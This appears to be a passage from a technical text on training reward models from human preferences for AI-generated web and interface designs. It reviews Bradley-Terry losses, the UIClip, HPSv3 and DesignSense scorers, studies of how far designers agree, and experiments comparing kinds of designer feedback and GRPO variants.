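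Suppose the reward model gives B, D, A and C the scores 2, 1, 0 and -1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37. B comes first with probability 7.39/11.48 = 0.64, D comes next with probability 2.72/4.09 = 0.67, and A beats C with probability 1/1.37 = 0.73. Multiplying the three gives a probability of 0.31 for that order, compared with 0.04 for an order picked at random from the 24. The loss is $-\log 0.31 = 1.16$. With two pages, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

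For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues instead broke each ranking of $K$ responses into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and averaged the Bradley-Terry loss over them. With the four scores above, the gaps are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the average loss is 0.21.

Rankings are an efficient way to collect pairs because the rater reads the prompt once for several responses, as Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) point out in *LiPO*. But the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine give less information than 36 separate comparisons because they aren't independent. If a designer puts B above D and D above A, then B above A follows. Six people who each judged one of the six bakery pairs could produce 64 different sets of answers, but only 24 of those form a consistent ranking. A strict ranking of nine carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of the 36 bits that 36 separate answers could carry. The same rater's mood and quirks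 also affect all the pairs. A designer who dislikes large photographs will mark B down in all three of its comparisons.

Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Each response could appear in $K-1$ separate updates, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single item in a training batch. The reward model then scores each response once, so nine responses need nine passes through the network instead of 36, and the pairs contribute one averaged gradient. The change greatly improved accuracy on comparisons held out of training. Because of the averaging, a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking of four, although it can hold about four times as much information.

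Even with this fix, Ouyang and colleagues trained for only one pass over the data, because further passes quickly overfitted. They also dropped ties, although their labelling interface encouraged raters to use them. If a designer can't choose between B and D, that is evidence that the two designs should have close scores. A developer could keep this evidence by training the predicted probability that B beats D towards 50%.

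### What the scores cannot mean

The rankings determine only the differences in score between pages for the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every bakery page leaves those differences unchanged, so the predicted probabilities don't change either. If the best bakery page scores 2.1 and the best tax dashboard scores 0.4, the bakery page isn't necessarily better, because no designer compared the two. The network will produce some offset between bakery pages and dashboards, but it can't be checked against the rankings. A developer who published every page that scores above 1 would be relying on that offset.

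Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that example responses written by people scored zero on average. GRPO doesn't need this step, since adding the same constant to every score doesn't change its advantages.

The size of the gaps depends on the raters as well as the pages. Suppose designers prefer B to D 82% of the time but click the wrong page in one comparison in ten. B then wins 75% of the comparisons, and the best-fitting gap shrinks from 1.5 to 1.1. Larger gaps shrink more, and no fitted gap can exceed 2.2, because even a page that no designer prefers wins one comparison in ten. By contrast, if every rater always prefers the legible page, training can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap, so the scale depends on when training stops.

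In reinforcement learning, the scale of the scores determines how strong the KL penalty is relative to the reward. Shrinking every score by a quarter has the same effect as raising $\beta$ by a third, unless GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the change. A developer who drops that division, as in Dr. GRPO, has to choose $\beta$ again for each new reward model.

A small gap between scores can also mean either that designers disagree or that they find the two pages equally good. If half the designers love B's photograph and half hate it, B and D may get nearly the same score. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists other ways in which people's preferences don't fit a single score: they change during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, can be circular when the choices are complex, and combine several qualities. If preferences among B, D and A consistently form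 a circle, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the three pages equal scores and predicts 50% for each comparison.

### From a screenshot to a score

Developers usually build a reward model from a network already trained on similar material. Ouyang and colleagues took a 6-billion-parameter language model and replaced its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number.

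A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, is a natural starting point for scoring designs. It processes the page's screenshot and the prompt, and a small added network turns its internal state into a score. During training, the same weights score both pages in a pair, and those weights are adjusted to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui et al., 2025) uses this setup for generated images, with Qwen2-VL-7B as the vision-language model.

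They also make one change to the loss. Their model outputs a mean and a spread for each image's score, treats the score as normally distributed, and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both images' distributions. If the means differ by 1.5 and each score has a standard deviation of 1, averaging lowers the predicted preference for the image with the higher mean from 82% to about 75%. This lets the model make a cautious prediction for a pair without moving the means closer together, which should help when annotators have made mistakes.

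A screenshot doesn't show whether the order button works, and the reward model may also receive it at low resolution. Ma and colleagues resize images to 448 by 448 pixels. UIClip, the interface scorer that Apple's team used to choose which pages its designers would see, reduces the shorter side of a screenshot to 224 pixels. For a desktop page 1,440 pixels wide, that shrinks 16-pixel text to about 2.5 pixels, which is too small to read. UIClip then slides a square window along the page and averages the results, which discards the order of the windows, so the score can't directly reflect that page D's order button is in the last one.

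### Measuring accuracy

The standard test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs, meaning the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the page the person preferred. Random guessing would have an accuracy of about 50%.

Holding out whole prompts is safer than holding out individual pairs. If "B over D" is in the training data and "B over A" is in the test set, the model has already trained on page B. Developers can also hold out people. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on rankings from four fifths of their labellers and tested them on rankings from the rest. Accuracy was 72.4% for the labellers in the training data and 69.6% for the others, so most of what the models learned carried over to new people.

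A reward model can't get a perfect score when raters disagree. Suppose two raters agree on 81% of pairs. If they disagree only on pairs where people are evenly split, no model can predict a single rater's choices more than 81% of the time. If every pair is equally contentious, the limit is 89%, because a model that always predicts the majority choice will match a given rater more often than another rater would.

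### Reward models for images, interfaces and layouts

*UIClip* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) scores app and web interfaces, and *DesignSense* (Gopal, Jain and colleagues, 2026), trained at Adobe, scores graphic layouts. Together with HPSv3, these models cover a wide range of data sizes and kinds of rater.

| Model | Starting network | Human comparisons | Main raters | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
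| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 1.17 million | Screened annotators, Midjourney users | 76.9% |
| UIClip | CLIP B/32, 151 million parameters | 892 | 12 designers and design students | 75.1%, half of it on synthetic pairs |
| DesignSense | InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 10,235 | Mostly crowd workers | 73.2% |

The accuracies come from different tests, so they don't rank the models.

#### HPSv3

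Ma and colleagues collected images from 16 generators and added 57,759 high-quality photographs as examples of the highest quality. To qualify, annotators had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair of images. For images from the commercial generator Midjourney, the team instead used the choices Midjourney's users had made among four pictures.

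Replacing the starting network made far more difference than changing the loss. Accuracy on the HPSv3 test set was 63.5% with CLIP, an older model that matches images to captions. It was 66.3% with the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL and 76.9% with the 7-billion-parameter version. The largest network reached 76.3% with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so modelling the uncertainty added 0.6 points. It added 2.2 points on the test set of PickScore, an earlier image scorer.

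The reward model is much better at comparing generators than at comparing individual images. Its average scores rank 11 generators almost as people do, with a rank correlation of 0.94, because random errors on single images cancel out when averaged over thousands of images. Reinforcement learning requires the model to compare completions from the same generator, which is harder.

Ma and colleagues also used HPSv3 to choose among candidates. Their procedure picks the best of four generators for a prompt, then repeatedly generates variations on the highest-scoring image. In a study of 100 images, people preferred the results 87% of the time over those of the same procedure run with ImageReward, another learned scorer. When run with PickScore, the procedure produced oversaturated colours, an early sign that selecting hard on a flawed score can make images worse.

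#### UIClip

Wu, Peng and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a network from them alone, so they created comparisons automatically. They crawled nearly 300,000 web pages and damaged copies of each, for example by swapping colours, reducing text contrast or adding noise to the spacing. This produced 2.3 million examples, and they assumed that each original was better than its damaged copy. Their model, UIClip, scores a screenshot by how well it matches the text "ui screenshot. well-designed." followed by a description of the screen. One of its training losses is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to that score.

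In contrast, each of the designers' 892 pairs contained two different screens with the same purpose, such as two login pages. Wu, Peng and colleagues kept similar screens together when they divided the data, so both screens in a pair were always in the same subset.

UIClip's headline accuracy of 75.1% covers 201 pairs ranked by designers and 201 synthetic pairs. The model scored 87.1% on the synthetic pairs, which implies about 63% on the designers' pairs. So it detects damage well but is only modestly better than chance at choosing between two real designs. It is suited to weeding out obviously bad pages, but is a poor substitute for a designer in ranking the rest.

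Adding the designers' training pairs lowered the combined accuracy slightly, to 73.9%. Wu, Peng and colleagues suggest that there were too few of these pairs. The drop was five pairs out of 402, which could easily be chance. With only 618 training pairs, the experiment can't show much about the value of human rankings.

General-purpose models did badly on this test. GPT-4V, for example, scored 51.6% and refused to answer about a tenth of the questions. But these models were from early 2024, and later ones have come much closer to specialised scorers.

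#### DesignSense

Gopal and colleagues built pairs in which both layouts contain the same text and pictures in different arrangements. This removes much of the confusion that arises when B and D differ in photograph, length and button position at once. They started from about 19,300 existing templates and used the layout generator AesthetiQ to rearrange them for canvases of different shapes. They used GPT-4o to discard layouts with overlapping or overflowing elements and OpenAI's o3 to tidy the rest. They then selected the pairs whose layouts differed most.

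Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged about 80% of the pairs, and the researchers judged the rest. Each judge could answer "left", "right", "both good" or "both bad". The developer can tell from a "both bad" answer that even the winner is a bad page.

DesignSense predicts one of the four answers and doesn't produce a separate score for each layout. The researchers trained it on 8,735 of the human judgements and on templates they had deliberately spoiled by moving or resizing elements, much as UIClip's crawler had done. When both the person and the model picked a winner, they agreed 73.2% of the time, compared with 69.8% without the spoiled templates and 55.3% for the network before any training on layouts. HPSv3, a reward model trained on over a million image comparisons, reached only 60.2% on these layouts, so it isn't a reliable judge of arrangement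 without further training.

DesignSense's advantage over a model judge is less clear. With a few examples in its prompt, o3 picked the same winner as people 71.9% of the time, 1.3 points below DesignSense. On a test of at most 1,000 pairs, that gap could be due to chance. A model can also raise its score by answering "both bad" on difficult pairs, since the measure excludes pairs answered that way. DesignSense has a clear lead on the full four-way question, with 51.9% correct against 38.5% for o3. In a pilot, human judges agreed with one another on 56% of four-way answers.

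Gopal and colleagues also tested layouts from sources that the training data didn't cover. Agreement on the winner was 72.2% for 500 pairs from a different collection and 92.3% for pairs from a different generator. The second figure may be higher because those pairs were easier. Cohen's kappa, which corrects four-way agreement for chance, was 0.25 for them, slightly below the 0.29 on the original test.

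They then put the model to work in two ways:

- For reinforcement learning, they retrained AesthetiQ with DesignSense as the judge in place of ViLA, a general vision-language model. They used AesthetiQ's own preference-based method, not GRPO. The generator's win rate rose from 14.3% to 18.0% according to GPT-4o and from 15.5% to 18.4% according to GPT-5.
- For choosing among candidates, they generated ten layouts per request, used DesignSense to compare them in pairs, and kept the best. The win rate against the original templates rose from 16.6% to 20.2%, again according to GPT-5.

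Both gains are modest, and no person judged either. GPT-5 agreed with people on 70.3% of the clear choices in the DesignSense test, so its judgments are weak evidence that people would notice an improvement of three or four points.

#### Labels instead of comparisons

In *Uni-Layout*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used absolute labels instead of comparisons. Annotators with more than five years of graphic design experience labelled 100,000 generated layouts as qualified or unqualified, and the researchers trained an evaluator to predict the label and a confidence. Absolute labels can show that every page in a group fails, but they do not rank two pages that both pass. The confidence is an imperfect substitute for a ranking because it measures how sure the classifier is, not how good the layout is.

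### Putting the reward model in the ranker's place

The developer then uses the reward model's scores instead of the designer's ranking in each GRPO step. Suppose the scores for the bakery pages are 1.9 for B, 1.6 for D, 0.2 for A and -1.7 for C. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 1.64, which gives advantages of 0.85, 0.67, -0.18 and -1.34.

The designer's ranking alone would have given 1.16, 0.39, -0.39 and -1.16. The reward model scores B and D as nearly equal and C as far worse. A single ranking can't show these distances, but the model can learn them from many rankings, because designers disagree about close pairs and agree when one design is clearly better. The order of the model's scores may still be more reliable than their size.

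A pairwise judge like DesignSense can also supply the reward if each page's reward is its win rate against the others in its group, but a group of eight pages then needs 28 comparisons instead of eight scores.

A reward model saves time mainly because it can be reused. In the summarisation run by Choi and colleagues, the reward model produced 204,800 scores, saving people about 427 hours of ranking. Collecting the training data for a reward model still takes time. UIClip's designers spent about 54 seconds on each rating, including writing a description, and at that pace DesignSense's 8,735 training judgements would take about 131 hours. But the developer has to collect the data only once. Ouyang and colleagues used a single reward model to train policies of every size, scoring 256,000 completions for each.

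In exchange, the policy learns from a scorer that is often wrong. At 73% accuracy, the reward model would misorder an average of 1.6 of the six bakery pairs. Accuracy during GRPO training could well be lower, because Gopal and colleagues chose layouts that differed as much as possible, while the completions in a GRPO group all come from one policy and may look alike. It can fall further as the policy's pages become less like the ones people ranked.

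Random mistakes in the reward model slow learning but largely average out over thousands of groups. A consistent mistake, such as overrating large photographs, pushes the policy in the same direction in every group. Held-out accuracy can't distinguish the two, since a model with scattered errors and a model with a fixed bias can both score 73%.

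## Studies of designers as raters

A reward model can learn from designers' choices only to the extent that those choices follow a pattern. Researchers who showed the same generated designs to many people found that the pattern is fairly weak.

### How often designers agree

In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had 20 designers compare mobile app screens. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the screens as code, four for each of 100 prompts. Every designer judged all 600 pairs of screens that shared a prompt, which gave 12,000 labels. The designers answered on a four-point scale, from "A much better than B" to "B much better than A", with no option for a tie.

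On average, two designers picked the same winner 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic that is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.248, because 62.4% is about a quarter of the way from 50% to 100%. When the strength of the preference also had to match, agreement fell to 38.6%, partly because designers used the scale differently. One designer chose the two milder options for 6% of pairs and another for 99.5%, so "much better" indicates a far stronger preference from the second designer than from the first.

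Agreement also depended on the type of screen. It was 72% for forms, 66% to 68% for lists, diallers and search screens, and only 54% to 57% for login flows, media players, camera screens and pages of terms. Peng and colleagues suggest that people agree more when a screen has a structured layout and a clear main action.

People agree much more on which design is closer to a target than on which is better. In *LongWebBench* (2026), three annotators scored generated web pages for visual fidelity, and their scores correlated at 0.78 to 0.85. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.8 means two annotators would put a random pair of pages in the same order about 80% of the time. So the low agreement on app screens probably isn't due to people being unable to judge screenshots.

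### Agreement as a limit on accuracy

The limit that disagreement puts on a reward model's accuracy can be written as a formula. Suppose that in every pair a share $p$ of designers prefers the more popular page, so that $p$ is also the best accuracy a model can reach. Two designers agree if both choose the popular page or both choose the other one, so the agreement rate $a$ determines $p$:

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

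Suppose two independent raters agree 64% of the time. Then $p = (1 + \sqrt{2(0.64) - 1})/2 \approx 0.76$, so even a model that has learned the shared taste perfectly will mispredict a single rater's choice on almost one pair in four. At 50% agreement, $p$ is 0.5, so there is no shared taste to learn and collecting more rankings won't help.

In practice, raters disagree more on some pairs than on others, which lowers the limit, at worst to the agreement rate itself. The limit is therefore between 64% and 76% for an agreement rate of 64%, and between 62% and 75% for the 62.4% rate in DesignPref.

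*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), a later paper, allows a closer estimate. It describes 20 people who judged the same 600 pairs, producing 12,000 labels. Its agreement figures are identical to those of DesignPref, so it is almost certainly a second analysis of the same data and not a replication. But the two papers describe the raters differently. According to the DesignPref paper, all of them had at least a year of professional experience, and the task was meant to take about 90 minutes, or nine seconds a pair. According to the later paper, they ranged from students with one introductory design course to people with design-related jobs, and they took between two and a half and four hours.

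The second paper reports that people's mild choices matched the majority 66.9% of the time and their strong choices 77.7% of the time. Weighted by how often people made each kind of choice, these figures average about 69.5%. This slightly overestimates the limit on a shared model's accuracy, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The 73% accuracy that DesignSense reached on layouts is therefore probably out of reach for any shared model on these app screens.

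The limit applies to predicting one person's choice. To measure how well a reward model has learned shared taste, a developer can instead test it against the majority choice of many raters, and the same model will score higher.

### Noise to average away or taste to keep

Designers may disagree because they judge carelessly or because they want different things. If carelessness is the cause, a developer should average out the disagreement. *CANVAS* (2025), a benchmark for models that work in design software, collected three labels per pair from design experts and kept the majority choice. If each rater independently matches the shared taste 75% of the time, a majority of three matches it 84% of the time.

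*AUV-Bench* (2026) was stricter with its raters. It recruited 51 professional designers, showed them examples of what each score from 1 to 5 should look like, and inspected how each designer spread the scores. It discarded all the ratings from seven of them. This can remove careless raters, but an unusual spread of scores isn't proof of carelessness. The DesignPref designer who almost never called one screen "much better" may have been as good as anyone else at picking the better screen.

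Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025), in *UI-Bench*, asked experts which of two sites they would be more likely to deliver to a client, because they worried that asking which one the experts liked more would bring out personal taste. The 194 experts, mostly designers, web developers and researchers, compared finished websites and web apps that ten commercial tools had each built for the same 30 client briefs. The experts had to view both sites in full before voting, and they didn't know which tool had made which.

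The experts cast 4,075 votes. Orchids, the highest-rated tool, won 67.5% of its comparisons, and Replit, the lowest-rated, won 38.9%. The tools in the middle were too close to separate. The 45 pairs of tools and 30 briefs made 1,350 possible match-ups, so each got about three votes on average. The votes, like HPSv3's average scores, can therefore be used to rank generators but not to decide which of two particular sites is better. Everyone answered the same question, so there is no way to tell from this study whether the client wording made experts agree more.

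Peng and colleagues argue for keeping the disagreement because the diversity of taste is "not noise to average away" but the signal that makes personalisation possible. To support this, they asked the raters to explain their choices on the 106 pairs that had split 10–10 or 11–9, and 13 of the raters did. Their explanations described recurring trade-offs. On a screen offering a paid upgrade, for example, half the raters preferred a light version and half a dark one. Others disagreed over whether a screen should have large decorative images, show many options at once or put a single button in front of everything else.

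They also checked whether each person kept to the same concerns across prompts, by repeatedly splitting the prompts in half and scoring the person's explanations separately in each half. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.92 for readability against visual polish and 0.84 for simplicity against completeness, but only 0.68 for imagery and 0.53 for light against dark. This is decent evidence that people explain their choices in consistent ways, but weaker evidence about the choices themselves, since someone who always writes "clean and readable" would score as consistent whatever they picked.

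The best way to separate noise from taste is to have people judge the same pairs again without seeing their first answers. If disagreement is pure noise, people will contradict their own earlier choices as often as they contradict a colleague, whereas if it is pure taste, they will hardly ever do so. In the follow-up, raters kept 92.7% of their choices, but seeing their earlier answers first probably made them more likely to do so. Peng and colleagues also note that some people changed their choice when they saw the same or a similar comparison again.

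One could also check the DesignPref data for circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Each person judged all six pairs for each prompt, and random answers would produce a circle for 62.5% of prompts. A much lower rate would show that people follow a consistent preference, at least within one prompt. In *TASTE* (2026), groups of five designers compared AI-generated graphics in the same six-pair format, but the researchers fitted a strict ranking to each designer's answers, which hides any circles.

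### Modelling one designer at a time

If designers have stable individual tastes, a model trained on one designer should predict that designer's choices better than a model trained on everyone. Peng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning UIClip in several ways and measuring how often each version predicted an individual designer's choice on 120 held-out pairs.

| Training data for UIClip | Labels | Accuracy |
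|---|---|---|
| No designer labels | 0 | 55.1% |
| All designers, small sample | 360 | 56.7% |
| All designers, everything | 7,200 | 57.5% |
| One designer, winners only | 360 | 57.2% |
| One designer, winners and strength | 360 | 60.2% |

A model trained on one designer's preferences beat a model trained on all the designers' preferences by 2.7 percentage points, or about three more correct predictions out of 120, with a twentieth of the data. But the gain appeared only when training used the strength of each preference. Designers used the strength scale so differently that their pooled ratings are inconsistent, while a personal model can learn what "much better" means to one person. Part of the gain may therefore come from differences in how people use the scale.

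The 2026 paper starts from shared taste and adjusts it. The method treats a new user as a mixture of earlier raters, who all have equal weight at first. After the user gives answer $c$ to comparison $x$, the weight $\pi(d)$ of each earlier rater $d$ changes according to how likely that rater was to give the same answer:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(d) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(d)\, P(c \mid x, d).$$

Suppose a new user picks a dark screen that three earlier raters would have picked with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The raters' weights change from a third each to 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13. To predict the user's choice between two new screens, the model finds the 100 most similar pairs in its data and averages the earlier raters' labels for those pairs using these weights.

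With no answers from the new user, the method was right 61.1% of the time. Eight answers raised this to 62.1%. UIClip without designer labels scored 56.5% on the same test. A better way of using everyone's labels therefore gained 4.7 points, and personal information added 0.9. The gain from shared taste is nearly as large as the 5.1 points that the personal models gained over UIClip in the 2025 paper. On this evidence, designers have individual tastes, but most of what current models can predict is shared taste.

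Peng and colleagues then tried the method on 12 new users. GPT-5.2 wrote 16 screens for each prompt, using the user's written description of what they liked, and the preference model selected one. In blind comparisons, its selections won 60.4% of the time. Selections by a model judge that had read the same description won 50.9%, and screens made with no information about the user won 41.3%. The experiment is a promising use of best-of-N selection, but it didn't include a version of the preference model that ignored the user's eight answers, so tastes that users share could explain much of the win.

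Whether to keep the disagreement between designers depends on who the policy is for. If the policy serves everyone, the average is a reasonable target, and it hardly matters which page ranks higher when designers are evenly split. A studio that wants a recognisable style has good reason to train on one person's taste, as pipelines that use a single person's reference pool do.

### The Apple study: asking for repairs

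Wu and colleagues at Apple interpreted the disagreement differently. A designer who has to choose between two flawed pages can't show what is wrong with either, so the team tested whether designers' fixes to pages make better training data than their rankings.

For each of about 200 page descriptions, UIClip's filter had kept eight of the 32 pages that Qwen2.5-Coder wrote. The 21 designers, who had between 2 and more than 30 years of experience, gave feedback on these pages in four ways:

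- For ranking, they saw two pages for the same description and chose the better one. If both were bad, they chose the better starting point for repairs.
- For comments, they typed a list of criticisms of one page.
- For sketches, they drew boxes or points on the page and attached a short note to each.
- For revision, they edited the page themselves in the design program Sketch.

Each designer spent ten and a half minutes on each method, for a total of about 3.7 hours of designer time per method. Designers made almost five rankings a minute, while a revision took them nearly three and a half minutes.

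The team had to turn all of this feedback into pairs of a better and a worse page. Rankings already had that form. For comments and sketches, the team gave Qwen2.5-Coder the page's code and the designer's notes and asked it to make the changes. For sketches, it also received the piece of code behind each marked area. The team then labelled the rewritten page as better than the original. For revisions, the designer's edited page was the better one in the pair, so no rewriting by the model was needed.

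| Feedback | Pairs | Winning page | Researchers' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | The designer's choice | 49.2% |
| Comments | 152 | The model's rewrite | 57.3% |
| Sketches | 181 | The model's rewrite | 63.6% |
| Revision | 64 | The designer's edit | 76.1% |

The last column compares researchers with designers. Six members of the research team, all experts in human–computer interaction, chose the better design in each of a sample of the pairs. They didn't know which page was supposed to win or what kind of feedback had produced the pair. The percentages show how often a researcher's choice matched the winner derived from one designer's feedback, not how often the 21 designers agreed with one another.

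The four kinds of pair aren't equally hard to judge, although Wu and colleagues treat the percentages as a measure of data quality. A ranking pair contains two different pages that both passed UIClip's filter, while a revision pair shows one page before and after a professional spent several minutes fixing it, so the improvement should be easier to see. The 49.2% figure is also imprecise. If the 695 ratings were evenly divided among the four methods, the margin of error is about seven points, so the true figure could be as high as 56%.

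This uncertainty matters because there were so many rankings. A label that follows shared taste with probability $p$ provides evidence proportional to $(2p-1)^2$, which equals $2a-1$ in the formula above. Multiplying this by the number of pairs gives a rough total of 49 for sketches, 33 for revisions, 22 for comments and zero for rankings. But if the true agreement on rankings were 55%, they would total 106, more than twice as much as the sketches, and only training on them could show how much evidence they provided.

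#### From feedback to a trained policy

The team trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback. Each one started from a version of UIClip that had never seen human preferences, and training changed only its last layer. Instead of the Bradley-Terry loss, they used

$$\text{loss} = \max(0,\; s^- - s^+ + m),$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of the better and worse page and $m$ is 0.01. The loss is zero once the better page leads by at least 0.01, so training then ignores that pair.

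The designers had seen only the top eight pages for each description, so their feedback contained few really bad pages. The team therefore added pairs from all 32 pages, used UIClip to pick the better page in each, and sampled these pairs about half the time. Training lasted for 100 steps of 32 pairs, so each revision pair came up about 25 times, each sketch pair about nine times and each ranking pair once or twice.

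Next, the policy wrote 32 pages for each of about 11,600 new descriptions, and the reward model scored them. For each description, the team paired the highest-scoring page with another chosen at random. They then trained the policy on these pairs with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a preference term to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y^+) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y^+)}{\text{odds}(y^-)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P(y)}.$$

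Here $P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the policy's per-token probabilities for page $y$, and the team set $\lambda$ to 1. If $P$ is 0.80 for the better page and 0.75 for the worse one, the odds are 4 and 3 and the preference term is 0.56. The term falls as the gap widens. Unlike DPO, ORPO doesn't compare the policy with a reference copy, so the loss doesn't directly penalize drift from the starting point. The team made only one pass over the pairs, which limits how far the policy can drift.

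#### The contests

The same six researchers then judged the trained policies. In each comparison they saw screenshots from two anonymous models for the same description and chose the better design. The first contest had 405 comparisons between six models: the original Qwen2.5-Coder, a version trained with UIClip as the reward model, and one version for each kind of feedback.

The policy trained on sketches came first, slightly ahead of the one trained on revisions, though that difference could be chance. Both beat the original model, as did the policy trained with UIClip alone, which had learned to avoid obvious faults such as overlapping text. Training on comments or rankings made no clear difference, and any losses were too small to be statistically significant. So 181 sketches improved the policy more than 1,063 rankings that took designers the same amount of time.

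In the second contest, the team used the sketch reward model to train two other models, the small Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and the newer Qwen3-Coder. Both showed statistically significant improvement, and the trained Qwen3-Coder beat GPT-5, a much larger proprietary model. This is an impressive result for 3.7 hours of designers' time, but the contest favored the trained models because their training had used the same prompt template as the test, which asked for a page resembling an award-winning iPhone app and banned JavaScript. Choosing a better starting model mattered more than the feedback, since Qwen3-Coder without design training beat the sketch-trained Qwen2.5-Coder.

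A more serious problem is that the judges were the same researchers who had disagreed with the designers' rankings half the time. If their taste differs from the designers', even a policy that learned the rankings perfectly would look no better to them. The contest therefore can't show whether the rankings were noisy or reflected a taste the researchers didn't share. Having the designers judge the trained policies would help distinguish these explanations.

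Still, repairs have an advantage that doesn't depend on these results. Wu and colleagues give the example of a checkout page on which shoppers can't easily find the total cost. One designer might highlight the total with colour and another might move it into an empty area. Paired with the original page, either revision trains the reward model to prefer a visible total to a hidden one. If the designers had instead ranked two generated pages, both pages might have had the same fault, and the rankings could have cancelled out because the designers disagreed about something else. A revision can also introduce a good idea that the policy would rarely produce, whereas designers who rank can only choose among pages the policy has already generated.

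### Learning from repairs to finished sites

The Apple team used designers' feedback to train a scorer. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents RELIEF, a method that instead uses SFT to train the policy directly on repaired websites.

Two models, Qwen 3.8 27B and Inkling Small, built 200 working imitations of real websites. Then 24 people did tasks on the sites while a browser extension recorded their screens, which gave 355 usable recordings. Afterwards, they watched their own recordings and wrote down what had been hard to use.

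Li and colleagues compared these written criticisms with three other sources. Gemini 3.8 checked the recordings for signs of confusion. An AI agent operated the sites and reported problems, and another agent read the code without running it. A coding agent then repaired each site using one set of criticisms at a time.

The policy builds a site over many steps, and the repair comes after the last one, so a repaired site can't be used directly as a training example. The researchers traced each changed line back to the step that had written it and rewrote that step to include the change. They replayed the whole sequence to check that it produced the repaired site, then fine-tuned the policy on the corrected sequence.

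An AI agent tested the trained policies by attempting 184 tasks on newly generated versions of 14 other websites.

| Source of criticism | Inkling Small | Qwen 3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 78.8% | 83.7% |
| Agent reading the code | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Users' written comments | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| Agent using the site | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Recordings of users | 84.8% | 90.8% |

Recordings did best for both models, ahead of written comments from the same people. This may be because people run into problems they don't think to mention, though the recordings also produced more criticisms (585 against 341). The gains over the untrained models were 11 and 13 tasks. Each site had about 13 tasks, so one site failing to load could cause a difference of that size.

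Six annotators also tried pairs of these sites and chose the one that better supported a given task. The policies trained on recordings again had the highest ratings, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Only one annotator judged each pair, so the study can't show how much the annotators agreed.

Criticisms from the agent that read the code led to some of the best repairs, raising task completion on Inkling's existing sites from 81% to 86%. But the repaired sites were the worst training data, and training on them made Inkling worse at building new sites. A developer therefore can't choose a source of feedback just by checking whether it improves existing pages.

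The evidence on how best to use designers' feedback comes largely from one overlapping group of researchers. Jason Wu, for example, co-wrote RELIEF, the Apple study, both papers on individual taste and UIClip. The evidence would be stronger if other researchers repeated the main comparisons.

### Whether the preferred page works better

When designers rank bakery page B above D, they predict that B will serve customers better, or they like it more. Their ranking doesn't measure how many people order bread. The judges in the Apple study saw only screenshots, so they couldn't tell whether a button worked. Jung and colleagues limited their benchmark to visual craft and left out loading time and accessibility. They also note that experts' taste matches ordinary users' only moderately well.

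Some of the missing information can't be seen in a screenshot. *PerceptUI* (2026) reports that models judging generated websites from screenshots had low agreement with human preferences, and suggests that some preferences depend on how a page behaves in use. RELIEF comes closer to measuring use, but an AI agent did the tasks in its main test, and such an agent can succeed by a route that few people would take.

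A company can measure a design's effect on users with an A/B test, which shows two versions of a page to different visitors and compares what they do. *Squoosh Bench* (2026) collects 318 past A/B tests. In 68 of them, neither version clearly won, so even real visitors' behaviour often doesn't show which of two designs is better. The best general-purpose model correctly predicted 61.6% of the outcomes, compared with 43.1% for always picking the new version. A designer's ranking is the same kind of prediction, but annotation studies don't test it against what visitors do.

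## Controlled comparisons of reward signals in training

To test a reward signal, researchers can train the same model twice on the same prompts and change only the reward. The Apple study did this with different kinds of designer feedback. Other teams have compared ranks with scores, and judges given a page's code with judges given its screenshot. But they mostly used models to evaluate the results.

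### Ranks against scores in text

Choi and colleagues tested whether GRPO benefits from the size of a reward model's scores. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarise posts and to chat. For each model and task, one run used GRPO's standardised scores and another used GOPO's evenly spaced ranks. Both runs had the same reward model, learning rate and batch size of 128 prompts with eight completions each.

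GOPO raised the reward faster than GRPO throughout. The table shows the step at which GOPO reached GRPO's final reward on held-out prompts, and the step at which it had drifted as far from the starting model as GRPO ever did. The last column shows how often GPT-5 preferred the GOPO policy from the reward-matching step over the final GRPO policy.

| Model | Task | Step of equal reward | Step of equal drift | GPT-5 prefers GOPO |
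|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Summarising | 250 of 500 | 275 | 52% |
| 4B | Summarising | 125 of 250 | 125 | 50% |
| 8B | Summarising | 100 of 200 | 100 | 52% |
| 4B | Chat | 175 of 250 | – | 52% |
| 8B | Chat | 125 of 200 | – | 53% |

(The held-out rewards for the 4B model on summarising are on a different scale from all the others, so that row is less certain.)

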